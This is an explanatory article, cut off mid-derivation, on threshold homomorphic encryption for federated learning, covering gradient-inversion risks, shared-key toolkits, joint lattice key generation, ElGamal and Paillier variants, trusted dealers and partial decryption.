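# Threshold Key Generation and Distributed Decryption in Collaborative Machine Learning

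## Why split the decryption key among the parties?

Threshold homomorphic encryption lets a group of organisations add up private numbers without any member being able to decrypt anything alone. "Homomorphic" means a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers directly. "Threshold" means the decryption key exists only in pieces, one for each member, and a minimum number of members must cooperate to decrypt. Cryptographers have proposed this kind of encryption for federated learning, which trains one machine learning model on data that several hospitals, banks or phone users hold separately.

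In collaborative machine learning, the parties exchange model updates and never their records, but someone who sees the updates can sometimes reconstruct the records. Encryption protects the updates only from people who don't have the decryption key, and some well-known toolkits give every party a complete copy of it.

### One round of training

Federated learning usually involves N parties, each with its own data, and an aggregation server that coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends every party the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each party trains the model on its own data, which changes the weights slightly. It then sends back an update, either the new weights or their difference from the old ones. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. The parties stop when the model no longer improves.

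Most projects combine updates by federated averaging, or FedAvg, which gives more influence to parties with more data. If $w_i$ is the update of party $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that party's fraction of all the training examples, the new model is

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i w_i .$$

The server needs only this sum, not the individual updates $w_i$. If each party multiplies its update by $\lambda_i$ before sending it, the server just adds what it receives.

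Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, ran a project of this kind on Swedish health registry data. They divided the records of 660,427 people by county among four sites and trained models to predict who would develop serious heart disease within four years. Training took 250 rounds, and in each round every site made 20 passes over its own data.

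A typical "cross-silo" project has four institutional sites that stay online. In a "cross-device" project, the parties are phones or sensors, often in large numbers, that can connect or disconnect at any time. This difference matters once the parties hold pieces of a key, because a phone that drops out takes its piece with it.

### What an update can reveal

A neural network learns from a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights in the first layer multiply the input directly, so their gradient contains the input times a scaling factor. When only one training example has activated a neuron, the gradient reveals that example exactly. Parties normally train on batches of many examples, whose contributions to the gradient are added together, and for some years that made large batches fairly hard to recover.

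Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed that mixing many examples into one update gives little protection in one class of networks. Their attacker is the server, which observes honest training without tampering with it. From one round, it recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with the correct labels. The best earlier passive attack recovered about 65 examples on a network of the same width. The new attack requires a first layer that connects every input to every neuron and uses the common ReLU activation, whereas many image models start with convolutions. The update must also be the gradient of a single batch.

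Text is at least as exposed. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA fine-tuning, in which users adapt a large model by training small add-on matrices and send only those matrices to the server. In this attack, the server reconstructed the private text of users who were fine-tuning the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The reconstructions scored at or close to 1 on two measures of overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), another attack on language models, also works against parameter-efficient methods like LoRA and reportedly handles larger batches and longer sequences.

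Others think the danger is overstated, at least for images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that start from a guess and adjust it until it produces the same gradient as the real data. They judged reconstruction improbable against modern, performance-tuned image classifiers and object detectors, even when the update came from one image. Only the smallest of the three detectors they tried was vulnerable, and only when trained in an unusual mode. Their study leaves out attacks that solve for the input directly, like Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's, and attackers who already know a lot about what the data look like. It also leaves open whether the conclusions apply to text or tables.

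So the risk depends on the model, the data and the attack, and a party can seldom be sure in advance which case it is in. In autumn 2022 the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, ran its first "regulatory sandbox" pilot, advising two health-care providers that wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the authority concluded that the weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project went no further. They add that the authority has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the risks properly. Encrypting the updates prevents the server from reading them, whichever side is right about the attacks.

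### Adding numbers without reading them

In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt with the public key, and only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. An additively homomorphic scheme has one more operation, which turns two ciphertexts into a ciphertext of the sum:

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Add}(c_v, c_w)) = v + w .$$

The server can therefore add up encrypted updates and return an encrypted total, and it never needs the secret key.

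Current proposals mostly use lattice-based schemes, above all BFV and CKKS. Their security rests on the Ring Learning with Errors problem, in which an attacker cannot feasibly recover a secret from its products with public random values when a little random noise is added to each product. The secret key $s$ is a polynomial with $d$ coefficients, each of them −1, 0 or 1, and all arithmetic is modulo a large number $q$. The public key is a pair $(p_0, p_1)$, where $p_1$ is random and $p_0 = -s\,p_1 + e$. Here $e$ is a small random error, without which anyone could solve for $s$.

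To encrypt a block $m$ of up to $d$ values from its update, a party multiplies $m$ by a large scale $\Delta$, draws a small random $u$ and two fresh errors $e_0$ and $e_1$, and sends

$$c_0 = \Delta m + u\,p_0 + e_0, \qquad c_1 = u\,p_1 + e_1 .$$

To the server both halves look random. The holder of $s$ computes $c_0 + c_1 s$, in which the two large terms containing $p_1$ cancel, and is left with

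$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + (u\,e + e_0 + e_1 s).$$

The part in brackets is the error term, which every ciphertext has. When the server adds ciphertexts, it adds the first halves together and the second halves together, so both the messages and the error terms add up. BFV rounds the result to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$, which gives the exact total as long as the accumulated error stays below roughly half of $\Delta$. CKKS only divides by $\Delta$, so a small error remains in the last digits of the answer.

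That trace is tiny. If the coefficients of $e$, $e_0$ and $e_1$ are at most $B$ in absolute value, the error in a fresh ciphertext is at most $(2d+1)B$. Sharma and colleagues used CKKS with $d = 8192$ and $\Delta = 2^{40}$. Taking $B = 20$ for illustration, the error in a decrypted value is at most about 0.0000003 for one ciphertext and four times that for the sum of four. Consistent with this, their neural network reached an AUC of 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This gap is smaller than the spread between sites. The error still matters for security, because anyone who learns it exactly can work out the key.

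The more obvious drawback of encryption is that it makes updates larger. In the benchmark in NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, an update to a medical imaging model grew from 19 MB to 283 MB, and training took 16 to 20% longer. Sharma and colleagues' neural network needed 17 hours 42 minutes with encryption and 10 hours 29 minutes without. Encrypting and decrypting an update took about 0.02 seconds together, or five seconds over 250 rounds, so the cryptographic arithmetic accounts for almost none of that gap. A run with added noise and no encryption was nearly as slow.

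### One key for everyone

The simplest way to decrypt the total of the parties' updates is to generate one key pair and give the secret key to all the parties but not to the server. Each party encrypts its update, the server adds the encrypted updates, and each party decrypts the total.

Much of the available software gives every party the same private key. IBM's *Federated Learning meets Homomorphic Encryption* describes a private key that all the parties agree on as the standard implementation. In IBM's commercial product, according to its documentation, *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy*, the software generates a public and a private key for each experiment and distributes them among the parties, while the server receives no private key. (IBM has since marked the federated learning feature for removal.) NVIDIA's FLARE, the toolkit that Sharma and colleagues used,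 has a similar set-up. The program in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021) creates a single set of keys and writes it, secret key included, into the start-up folder of every client.

In the shared-key design, every party holds the same decryption key, and the server holds every party's encrypted update. If a party shares the key with the server, or the server shares the ciphertexts with a party, the two can decrypt every update. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, therefore consider the design secure only if the parties have private channels to the server and nobody colludes with it. Under those conditions, they consider it the simplest and most efficient choice, and they note that hospitals that know each other and sign agreements first may reasonably accept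 it.

I would put less weight on agreements than that suggests, because the key can leak without any party intending harm. A thief who breaks into one party's computer gets the key they all share, so each new party adds another place from which it can leak. A key that leaks late in the project also decrypts any ciphertexts the server has kept from earlier rounds.

In some designs, one party can read another's update even without the server's help. Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, examined hybrid schemes, in which a party encrypts its update with a fast conventional cipher and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. Because all parties hold the same secret key, any of them that intercepts both messages can decrypt the update. The security analysis of one such design in *Federated Learning*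 (2025) acknowledges this weakness. To prevent it, Costa and colleagues protect each cipher key with a random mask or the server's own public key. This stops parties from reading each other's traffic, but the server can remove the protection, so security still depends on the server not colluding with anyone.

### Splitting a secret

With secret sharing, no party holds a complete copy of the key. In additive secret sharing, the pieces are random numbers that add up to the secret. Suppose the secret is 17 and all sums wrap around at 101. Three parties could hold 58, 91 and 70. These add up to 219, which becomes 17 after subtracting 101 twice. Any two parties together know nothing about the secret, because the third number could be anything from 0 to 100. A real key has thousands of coefficients, and the same method works on each of them.

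Additive sharing suits lattice-based encryption because the secret key enters decryption only through the product $c_1 s$. If $s = s_1 + \dots + s_N$, then $c_1 s = c_1 s_1 + \dots + c_1 s_N$, so each party can compute its own term and nobody has to reassemble the key. Each $s_i$ is a key share, and the result a party computes from a ciphertext with its share is a partial decryption. All parties encrypt under one collective public key. A trusted dealer could create the secret key, distribute the shares and promise to delete the original, or the parties could run a protocol that produces the shares without anyone seeing the key.

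The drawback is that all N parties must take part, which makes this an n-of-n scheme. If one hospital's network fails, the others cannot decrypt the total. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme tolerates absences by hiding the secret in a curve. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and $t$ points fix a polynomial of degree $t-1$. To share the secret 17 so that any two parties can recover it, a dealer draws a line with height 17 at position 0 and a random slope, say 5. The parties at positions 1, 2 and 3 receive the heights 22, 27 and 32. Any two of them can draw the line and read off its height at 0. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line can be drawn through its point to every possible secret.

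In a $t$-of-$N$ scheme, any $t$ of the $N$ parties can decrypt together, and $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about the key. A low $t$ makes it easier to continue when parties are missing, but also makes it easier for a small group to decrypt without the others' knowledge.

### Who might misbehave

Cryptographers prove a scheme secure against a specific kind of opponent, and papers use a few standard terms to describe how parties may behave. A semi-honest party (often called "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. A malicious party may do anything, such as send malformed messages, lie about its share or deliberately stop responding. Collusion means that several parties, possibly with the server, pool what they know. Dropout means that a party stops responding, usually for an innocent reason such as a lost connection.

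The main security proof for *HE-OFT* (2026), a scheme for fine-tuning a model under encryption, covers a semi-honest opponent who controls the server and up to $t-1$ parties and sees everything they see. The paper also covers up to $t-1$ parties who deviate arbitrarily from the protocol, but only if the server is honest. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider only semi-honest parties. One reason they give is that, with plain averaging, a single malicious party can stop the model from learning anyway by sending an extreme update.

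### What encryption leaves open

Splitting the key protects each party's update while the updates are being added together, but it doesn't protect the sum. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call these two protections input privacy and output privacy. Their definition of a secure protocol requires only that colluding parties learn no more than they could infer from their own updates and the result. Sometimes they can infer a great deal, as in a project with two parties, where each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

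Larger groups protect each party's data better, though less than one might expect. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary, semi-honest party. Every party receives the model before and after a round, so it can compute the average update and subtract its own contribution. In one test, the remaining update covered 128 movie-review sentences from four other parties, and the attack recovered 100 of them word for word, with no false ones. Earlier attacks fail once the text in the total has more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. This attack still recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly with up to four times that many tokens. Recovery fell towards zero as the total covered more text, and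 the full method works only on language models with a particular internal layout. Encryption with a split key would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker used only the total, which the parties decrypt on purpose.

Clipping the gradients, a common precaution that caps their size, did not affect the attack. Adding random noise to the shared gradient cut exact recovery to zero at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Differential privacy formalizes the protection from such noise by guaranteeing that the output would look nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how close the outputs must be, and smaller values give stronger protection.

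The noise reduces accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the AUC of Sharma and colleagues' neural network fell from 0.680 to 0.657, and the proportion of future heart patients it caught fell from 18% to 8%. The AUC of their simpler model, which has 11 parameters, fell from 0.663 to 0.623 at $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, a setting so loose that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. They preferred encryption for their purposes, but the two methods protect against different threats, and the study did not test them together.

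A split key must meet three requirements. The parties must generate a public key without anyone ever holding the matching secret key. They must use their shares to decrypt the total without revealing the shares. The scheme must also keep working if parties drop out mid-round or cheat.

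## How do the parties create one public key when nobody may hold the secret key?

In lattice-based encryption, each party can make its own key pair, and the group can add the public keys. The sum works as an ordinary public key, and its secret key is the sum of the parties' secret keys. Because no party reveals its secret key, nobody ever computes the combined secret key.

In principle, the parties could already create the key with secure multiparty computation, which lets a group calculate any function of its members' private inputs. They would run a normal key generation program this way, and each would receive only the public key and one share of the secret key. Asharov, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE*, thought this unlikely to be practical because it takes many rounds of messages and a lot of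 general-purpose cryptography. They instead used the fact that the keys can be added together. Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, adapted their method to BFV and implemented it for both BFV and CKKS in Lattigo, an open-source library.

### Adding up the key pairs

The protocol of Mouchet and colleagues builds a public key $(p_0, p_1)$ of the usual form, $p_0 = -s\,p_1 + e$, in four steps.

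1. All N parties take the same random public polynomial $p_1$.
2. Party $i$ draws a secret polynomial $s_i$, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, and a small random error $e_i$. It shows neither to anyone.
3. Party $i$ publishes $p_{0,i} = -p_1 s_i + e_i$.
4. Anyone, including the aggregation server, adds up the published values.

The sum is

$$p_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{0,i} = -p_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i = -p_1 s + e ,$$

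where $s$ is the sum of the secrets and $e$ the sum of the errors. This has the form of an ordinary public key, so the parties encrypt with $(p_0, p_1)$ as they would with any other. Each $s_i$ also serves as party $i$'s key share, and nobody has to hand out shares afterwards. The result is an n-of-n scheme.

Each party sends a single message. With $d = 8192$ coefficients of 218 bits each, about the largest coefficient size that the usual security tables allow for that $d$, the message is about 223 kB. That is less than a thousandth of the size of the encrypted update in NVIDIA's benchmark. The parties do this once, and the key then works for any number of training rounds. Asharov and colleagues add that the parties could publish their contributions in advance and reuse them in many joint computations.

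The disadvantage is a little extra error, because each coefficient of $s$ can now lie between −N and N, and $e$ is a sum of N errors. In the worst case, the error in a fresh ciphertext grows from $(2d+1)B$ to $(2dN+1)B$, where $B$ is the largest error a party may draw. With the parameters used earlier for the Swedish heart disease project and its four sites, the worst-case error in one decrypted value rises from about 0.0000003 to 0.0000012. Mouchet and colleagues conclude that this growth is no concern even for large groups.

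### A toy example

Suppose three parties run the protocol with each polynomial replaced by a single integer modulo 10007. This version is completely insecure and only illustrates the arithmetic. The public random value is $p_1 = 1234$.

| Party | Secret $s_i$ | Error $e_i$ | Published value $-1234\,s_i + e_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1232 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1233 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1233 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | −1232 |

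The collective public key is the pair (−1232, 1234), where −1232 is 8775 when written as a number from 0 to 10006. The secret key is 1 and the combined error is 2, so the first entry is $-1234 \times 1 + 2 = -1232$. This entry happens to equal party 1's published value because the secrets and errors of parties 2 and 3 cancel out. Only the published column is visible to everyone. Each party knows its own row, and nobody sees the sums of the secrets or the errors.

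An eavesdropper can break this toy example in seconds. Party 1's secret must be −1, 0 or 1, and adding 1234 times each candidate to −1232 gives −2466, −1232 and 2, respectively. Only 2 is small enough to be an error, so the secret is 1.

### Why a published value hides the secret

Guessing the secret doesn't work against a real key. The secret has 8192 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, so the number of possible secrets has 3,909 digits.

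Algebra would be a better approach, because every coefficient of $p_{0,i}$ gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown coefficients of $s_i$. There are as many equations as unknowns, and without the errors a computer could solve them quickly. The errors make the standard method fail because, to eliminate an unknown, the solver multiplies one equation by a large number and subtracts it from another, which multiplies the error too. After enough steps the errors are as large as the modulus $q$, and the equations no longer contain usable information. The initial errors can be tiny. Mouchet and colleagues use the customary standard deviation of about 3.2 and maximum of about 20.

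The decisional version of Ring Learning with Errors (Ring-LWE) assumes that nobody can feasibly distinguish the pair $(-p_1 s_i + e_i,\ p_1)$ from two random polynomials. This is a stronger assumption than that nobody can find $s_i$. If it is true, an observer who collects all the published values cannot feasibly tell them from random noise.

The assumption also covers collusion. If every party except party 2 pools its secrets, the group can subtract its own contributions from the collective public key, but this leaves only party 2's published value, which the group already had. In the toy example, parties 1 and 3 know that their secrets add up to 2, so the full key is 1, 2 or 3, depending on party 2. With real polynomials, they would have to break party 2's key to find the full key. Mouchet and colleagues therefore claim security against any N − 1 semi-honest parties, so one honest party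 is enough to protect the key.

A party should not rerun the protocol with the same $s_i$ and $p_1$ but a new error. The messages would differ only in their errors, and someone who collected enough of them could average the errors away. Resending an identical message is harmless, but a group that has to start over should draw new secrets.

### A shared random value and authentic messages

The secrets add up only because every party multiplies its own secret by the same $p_1$. If party 2 had used a different value $p_1'$, the sum would contain $s_2 p_1'$ alongside $(s_1 + s_3)p_1$, and no single second half of the public key would match it. The parties therefore need a common random string, public randomness that they can all read and none of them controls. In practice they can agree on a short seed and expand it with a standard function into the thousands of coefficients of $p_1$. Mouchet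 and colleagues used the hash function BLAKE2b for this, which they consider sufficient for semi-honest parties.

No party should control $p_1$. In the toy example, $p_1$ is a plain number, so each secret can be read from its published value. A real $p_1$ is a polynomial with thousands of random coefficients, which mixes all the coefficients of $s_i$ together. A dishonest party that could choose $p_1$ could pick the constant polynomial 1234. Nothing would then be mixed, so anyone could find each coefficient of every secret with the same three guesses as in the toy example. Crude choices like this are easy to spot, but a carefully constructed $p_1$ can look random and still contain a hidden trapdoor. Deriving $p_1$ from a seed that nobody could have chosen for the purpose, such as a hash of the project's public agreement, prevents this.

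The parties also need authenticated channels, which let a receiver check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The messages don't need to be secret, since all of them are public. Without authentication, an intruder on the network could replace the collective public key with its own key, and each hospital would then encrypt its updates for the intruder. In federated learning, the parties usually talk only to the server, and a secure connection to the server proves only that a message came from the server. Each hospital therefore has to sign its contribution so that the other parties can check who made it.

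Neither requirement stops a party from contributing a false or biased value, for instance by choosing its own after seeing everyone else's. Mouchet and colleagues assume that no party does this.

### Passing the key along a chain

OpenFHE, another widely used open-source library, builds the key one party at a time. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) gives statisticians access to OpenFHE from the programming language R. Site 1 generates a normal key pair and passes its public key to site 2. Site 2 draws its own secret, adds its contribution to the key it received and passes the result to site 3. Each site keeps its own secret share, and the key from the last step is the collective public key.

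In the toy example, site 1 would send (−1232, 1234). Site 2 would add 1233 to the first number and send (1, 1234), and site 3 would add −1233 to get (−1232, 1234), as before. The chain needs no common random string, since site 1 picks $p_1$ and the others copy it. Site 1 therefore controls $p_1$, which a common random string is supposed to prevent, but this is harmless among semi-honest parties.

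The chain is also slower because the sites must act one after another. A hundred sites need a hundred steps, and a site that is offline holds up everyone behind it, whereas in the version by Mouchet and colleagues all parties can publish at the same time. The delay hardly matters for three hospitals that generate a key once, but the chain would be a poor fit for thousands of phones.

Narasimhan tested the chain on a Cox regression, the standard model of how patient characteristics affect survival, using data from 235 lymphoma patients, 133 of whom had died. Three molecular subtypes, with 115, 71 and 49 patients, stood in for three hospitals. Each time the fitting program tried a new set of coefficients, each site encrypted one number measuring how well those coefficients fitted its own patients, and the sites jointly decrypted the total. All five fitted coefficients came within $1.73 \times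 10^{-12}$ of those from a fit without encryption. Switching from a single decrypter took only a few lines of code. However, all three sites ran as objects in one R session, where any part of the program could reach any site's share. The package has no software for connecting separate machines, so the test shows that the arithmetic is accurate but not how well a real deployment would keep the shares apart.

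### Doing without a joint key

The parties could also skip joint key generation and use multi-key encryption, in which each party encrypts under its own public key and the server can still combine the ciphertexts. Only the parties whose data went into a result have to help decrypt it, so new parties can join at any time.

Mouchet and colleagues compared their scheme, which uses a collective public key, with a multi-key version of BFV. In the multi-key version, ciphertext size grows in proportion to the number of parties, and the time to multiply two ciphertexts grows with the square of that number. With a collective key, neither depends on the number of parties. They recommend the collective key whenever the participants are known in advance, which is normally true of a group of hospitals or banks.

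If the members of a group change, the sum of their secrets has to change too. Mouchet and colleagues describe how the old members can together re-encrypt an existing ciphertext under a new group's key. Federated averaging rarely needs this, because the parties encrypt new updates in every round and can make a new key between rounds.

### Keys for multiplying

A server that only adds ciphertexts needs only the ciphertexts. To multiply them or rearrange the values inside them, it also needs evaluation keys, each of which allows a particular operation without allowing decryption. The multiplication key is harder to make jointly than the public key because it is roughly an encryption of $s^2$, and squaring a sum of shares produces cross terms such as $s_1 s_2$ that no party can compute alone. Mouchet and colleagues solve this in two rounds. Each party first publishes an encryption of its own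 share, and these add up to an encryption of $s$. Each party then multiplies that sum by its own share and publishes the result with fresh noise, and the results add up to an encryption of $s^2$. Asharov and colleagues also needed a second round, but they showed that the parties can start encrypting data after the first. Federated averaging needs only sums, so most projects can leave evaluation keys out.

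### ElGamal keys

Threshold encryption is older than lattice-based cryptography, and its early versions used discrete logarithms. Given a suitable number $g$ and a large prime modulus, a computer can easily compute $g^x$, but it cannot feasibly recover $x$ from the result when the numbers are large enough. In the ElGamal scheme, $x$ is the secret key and $h = g^x$ is the public key.

Torben Pedersen showed how to create such a key jointly in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991). Each party picks a secret $x_i$ and publishes $h_i = g^{x_i}$. Multiplying powers of $g$ adds their exponents, so the product of all the $h_i$ is a public key for the sum of the secrets, and no errors accumulate however many parties take part. With modulus 23 and $g = 2$, for example, exponents wrap around at 11. Parties with the secrets 3, 5 and 7 publish 8, 9 and 13, whose product is 16 modulo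 23. The secrets add up to 15, which wraps around to 4, and $2^4$ is also 16.

Pedersen's protocol also produces a $t$-of-$N$ scheme directly, whereas lattice protocols usually produce one by re-sharing an $N$-of-$N$ key. Each party chooses a random polynomial of degree $t - 1$ whose value at 0 is its secret, as a dealer does in Shamir's scheme, and privately sends every other party one point on it. Each party then adds the points it has received to its own point on its own polynomial. The result is a point on the sum of all the polynomials, whose value at 0 is the full secret key.

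Suppose that any two of the three parties should be able to decrypt, and that all three use lines with a slope of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Party 1 receives 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 18, or 7 after wrapping around at 11. Party 2 receives 5, 7 and 9, which become 10. A line through 7 at position 1 and 10 at position 2 has height 4 at position 0, which is the secret key. (The parties would not really draw this line, since that would reveal the key.)

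A receiver can also check its points. Party 1's line starts at 3 and has slope 1, so party 1 publishes $2^3 = 8$ and $2^1 = 2$. Party 2, which received the point 5 from party 1, computes $2^5$ and $8 \times 2^2$ and finds that both are 9 modulo 23. If the two numbers differed, party 2 would know that party 1 had sent it a wrong point. Checking lattice contributions is more difficult because the errors prevent any such equation from holding exactly. The $t$-of-$N$ result also requires private channels between every pair of parties, whereas the n-of-n protocol of Mouchet and colleagues works entirely in public.

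For federated learning, the main problem with ElGamal is decryption. The scheme can add numbers if each party places its value $m$ in the exponent and sends the pair $(g^r,\ g^m h^r)$, where $r$ is random. Multiplying these pairs adds the values, but decrypting the result gives $g$ raised to the total, and someone then has to search for the total itself. With a known shortcut, finding a total among $2^{32}$ possibilities takes up to about 65,000 steps. For an update with a million weights, this takes up to about 65 billion steps per round.

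Hangyu Zhu and colleagues built a federated learning system on this foundation in *Distributed Additive Encryption and Quantization for Privacy Preserving Federated Deep Learning* (2021). They argued that earlier encrypted systems depended on a trusted third party to generate and distribute the keys. In their system, the participants generate the keys together, and a minimum number of clients can decrypt even if others are offline. To reduce communication and computation, the clients represent the model's parameters much more coarsely and the server combines them approximately, so nobody has to encrypt and decrypt the entire model. Zhu and colleagues reported that the system used less of both than existing encrypted methods, without a loss of performance.

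### Why Paillier is harder

Paillier's 1999 scheme can add encrypted numbers and decrypt the total directly, without the search. Its public key is $n = pq$, the product of two large secret primes. A party encrypts $m$ as $(1+n)^m r^n$ modulo $n^2$, where $r$ is random, and multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them. Each ciphertext can hold one very large number or many small ones packed side by side.

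Anyone who knows the prime factors $p$ and $q$ of a Paillier modulus can decrypt everything encrypted under it. To create a key without a dealer, the parties therefore have to produce a modulus with exactly two prime factors that none of them knows. Adding or multiplying individual keys does not achieve this. If each party picked its own modulus and the group multiplied them together, each party would know some of the factors, and the product would have too many.

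Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a solution in 1997 for the closely related RSA keys. Each party picks two random numbers. The sum of everyone's first numbers is the candidate for $p$, and the sum of the second numbers is the candidate for $q$. The parties compute $n$ with a secure multiplication that reveals only the product. They then have to test whether $n$ is a product of two primes without anyone seeing either candidate.

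A random odd number of 1024 bits is prime about once in 355 tries. Someone working alone can find a prime $p$ and then a prime $q$, which takes about 710 tries in total. A group that sees only the product $pq$ needs both candidates to be prime at once, which happens about once in 126,000 tries. Joint tests for divisibility by small primes remove most of the bad candidates early, but the remaining work is still far more than one polynomial multiplication and an addition per party. The parties also have to compute shares of the decryption key, which depends on the hidden factors.

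### When a trusted dealer still makes sense

A trusted dealer can replace joint key generation by picking $p$ and $q$, deriving the secret key and splitting it among the parties with a variant of Shamir's method. Ivan Damgård and Mads Jurik's threshold version of Paillier (2001) assumes such a dealer, and so do many systems that use it.

Dealers are convenient for lattice schemes as well. A dealer can choose a secret key with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, as in ordinary encryption, so the coefficients do not grow with the number of parties. Mouchet and colleagues note that their public key step works unchanged with shares of such a key. They think the parties might generate this small key themselves with known techniques, though they would need private channels. A dealer can also produce a $t$-of-$N$ sharing immediately, and parties need to be online only to receive their shares.

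A dealer who keeps a copy of the secret key can decrypt every update it obtains, and no test can prove that a copy no longer exists. But a dealer who does delete the key leaves the project better protected than the shared-key designs that IBM and NVIDIA offer. The choice depends on whether the group knows someone whom every member trusts and who will never see the ciphertexts. A national health authority might qualify, but the company that runs the aggregation server would not.

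### What each family relies on

The security proof for each of these schemes shows that breaking the encryption would mean solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard to solve in practice. None of the schemes has been proved secure without such an assumption.

ElGamal relies on the difficulty of the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to distinguish $g^{ab}$ from a random power of $g$, given $g^a$ and $g^b$. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can solve it. Paillier relies on the decisional composite residuosity assumption, that nobody can distinguish $n$-th powers modulo $n^2$ from other numbers without the factors of $n$. Anyone who can factor $n$ can distinguish them. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor integers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently. Someone could store today's ciphertexts and decrypt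 them once such a machine exists, which matters for medical data that remain sensitive for decades.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers, and the main ones use lattices.

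Those lattice papers do concern the schemes described here. Anthropic's most prominent result, from November 2026, is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time for a fixed number of components grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of each component, which is far slower than cryptographers had expected of any attack. The algorithm covers some versions of Ring-LWE and exploits polynomial rings whose size is a power of two. Mouchet and colleagues use such rings, as do most implementations of BFV and CKKS. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that, if the result is correct, Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm seems hopelessly impractical.

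CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, estimated that the new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of NIST's standards, many more than the best earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to change nothing for now. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. CIRG mentions separate attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices, which follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve), but these attacks are only slightly faster than exponential.

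It is less clear how much of this reassurance applies to homomorphic encryption, because the quantum speed-up grows with the size of the ring. The standards keep the ring small, at 256 to 1024 coefficients, and according to CIRG, the two main ones gain security by adding components of the same size. Homomorphic schemes use large rings, with 8192 coefficients in the Swedish project, and gain security by enlarging them. Neither CIRG nor Ryan estimated the resources an attack would need at those sizes. An attack would still need a large quantum computer, so the collective public keys in use today face no known practical threat.

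Groups that want to avoid the question could return to lattices without ring structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on these lattices, and CIRG regards the findings as evidence in favour of using them. The 2012 protocol of Asharov and colleagues works with such lattices and also adds up the parties' public keys. In its basic form, however, each ciphertext is a long list of numbers that encrypts a single bit, so encrypted model updates would be enormous.

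## How is the total decrypted from partial decryptions?

After the server adds up the encrypted updates, the parties need one more round of messages to decrypt the total. Each key holder multiplies part of the summed ciphertext by its key share and adds random noise to get its partial decryption. Adding all the partial decryptions to the rest of the ciphertext produces the total. In the scheme by Mouchet and colleagues, all N parties must contribute.

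### One round, step by step

Suppose the parties have created a collective public key $(p_0, p_1)$, and let $m_i$ be party $i$'s update, already multiplied by its weight $\lambda_i$.

1. Party $i$ encrypts its update as before, which gives $c_{0,i} = \Delta m_i + u_i p_0 + e_{0,i}$ and $c_{1,i} = u_i p_1 + e_{1,i}$.
2. The server adds all the first halves to get $c_0$ and all the second halves to get $c_1$. It sends the result to the parties.
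3. Party $i$ draws fresh smudging noise $\eta_i$ and computes its partial decryption, $h_i = c_1 s_i + \eta_i$.
4. Someone who holds $c_0$ and all the partial decryptions adds them up.

If $m$ is the total of the updates, $s$ the full secret key and $E$ the error term of the summed ciphertext, the result is

$$c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i = c_0 + c_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i = \Delta m + E + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i .$$

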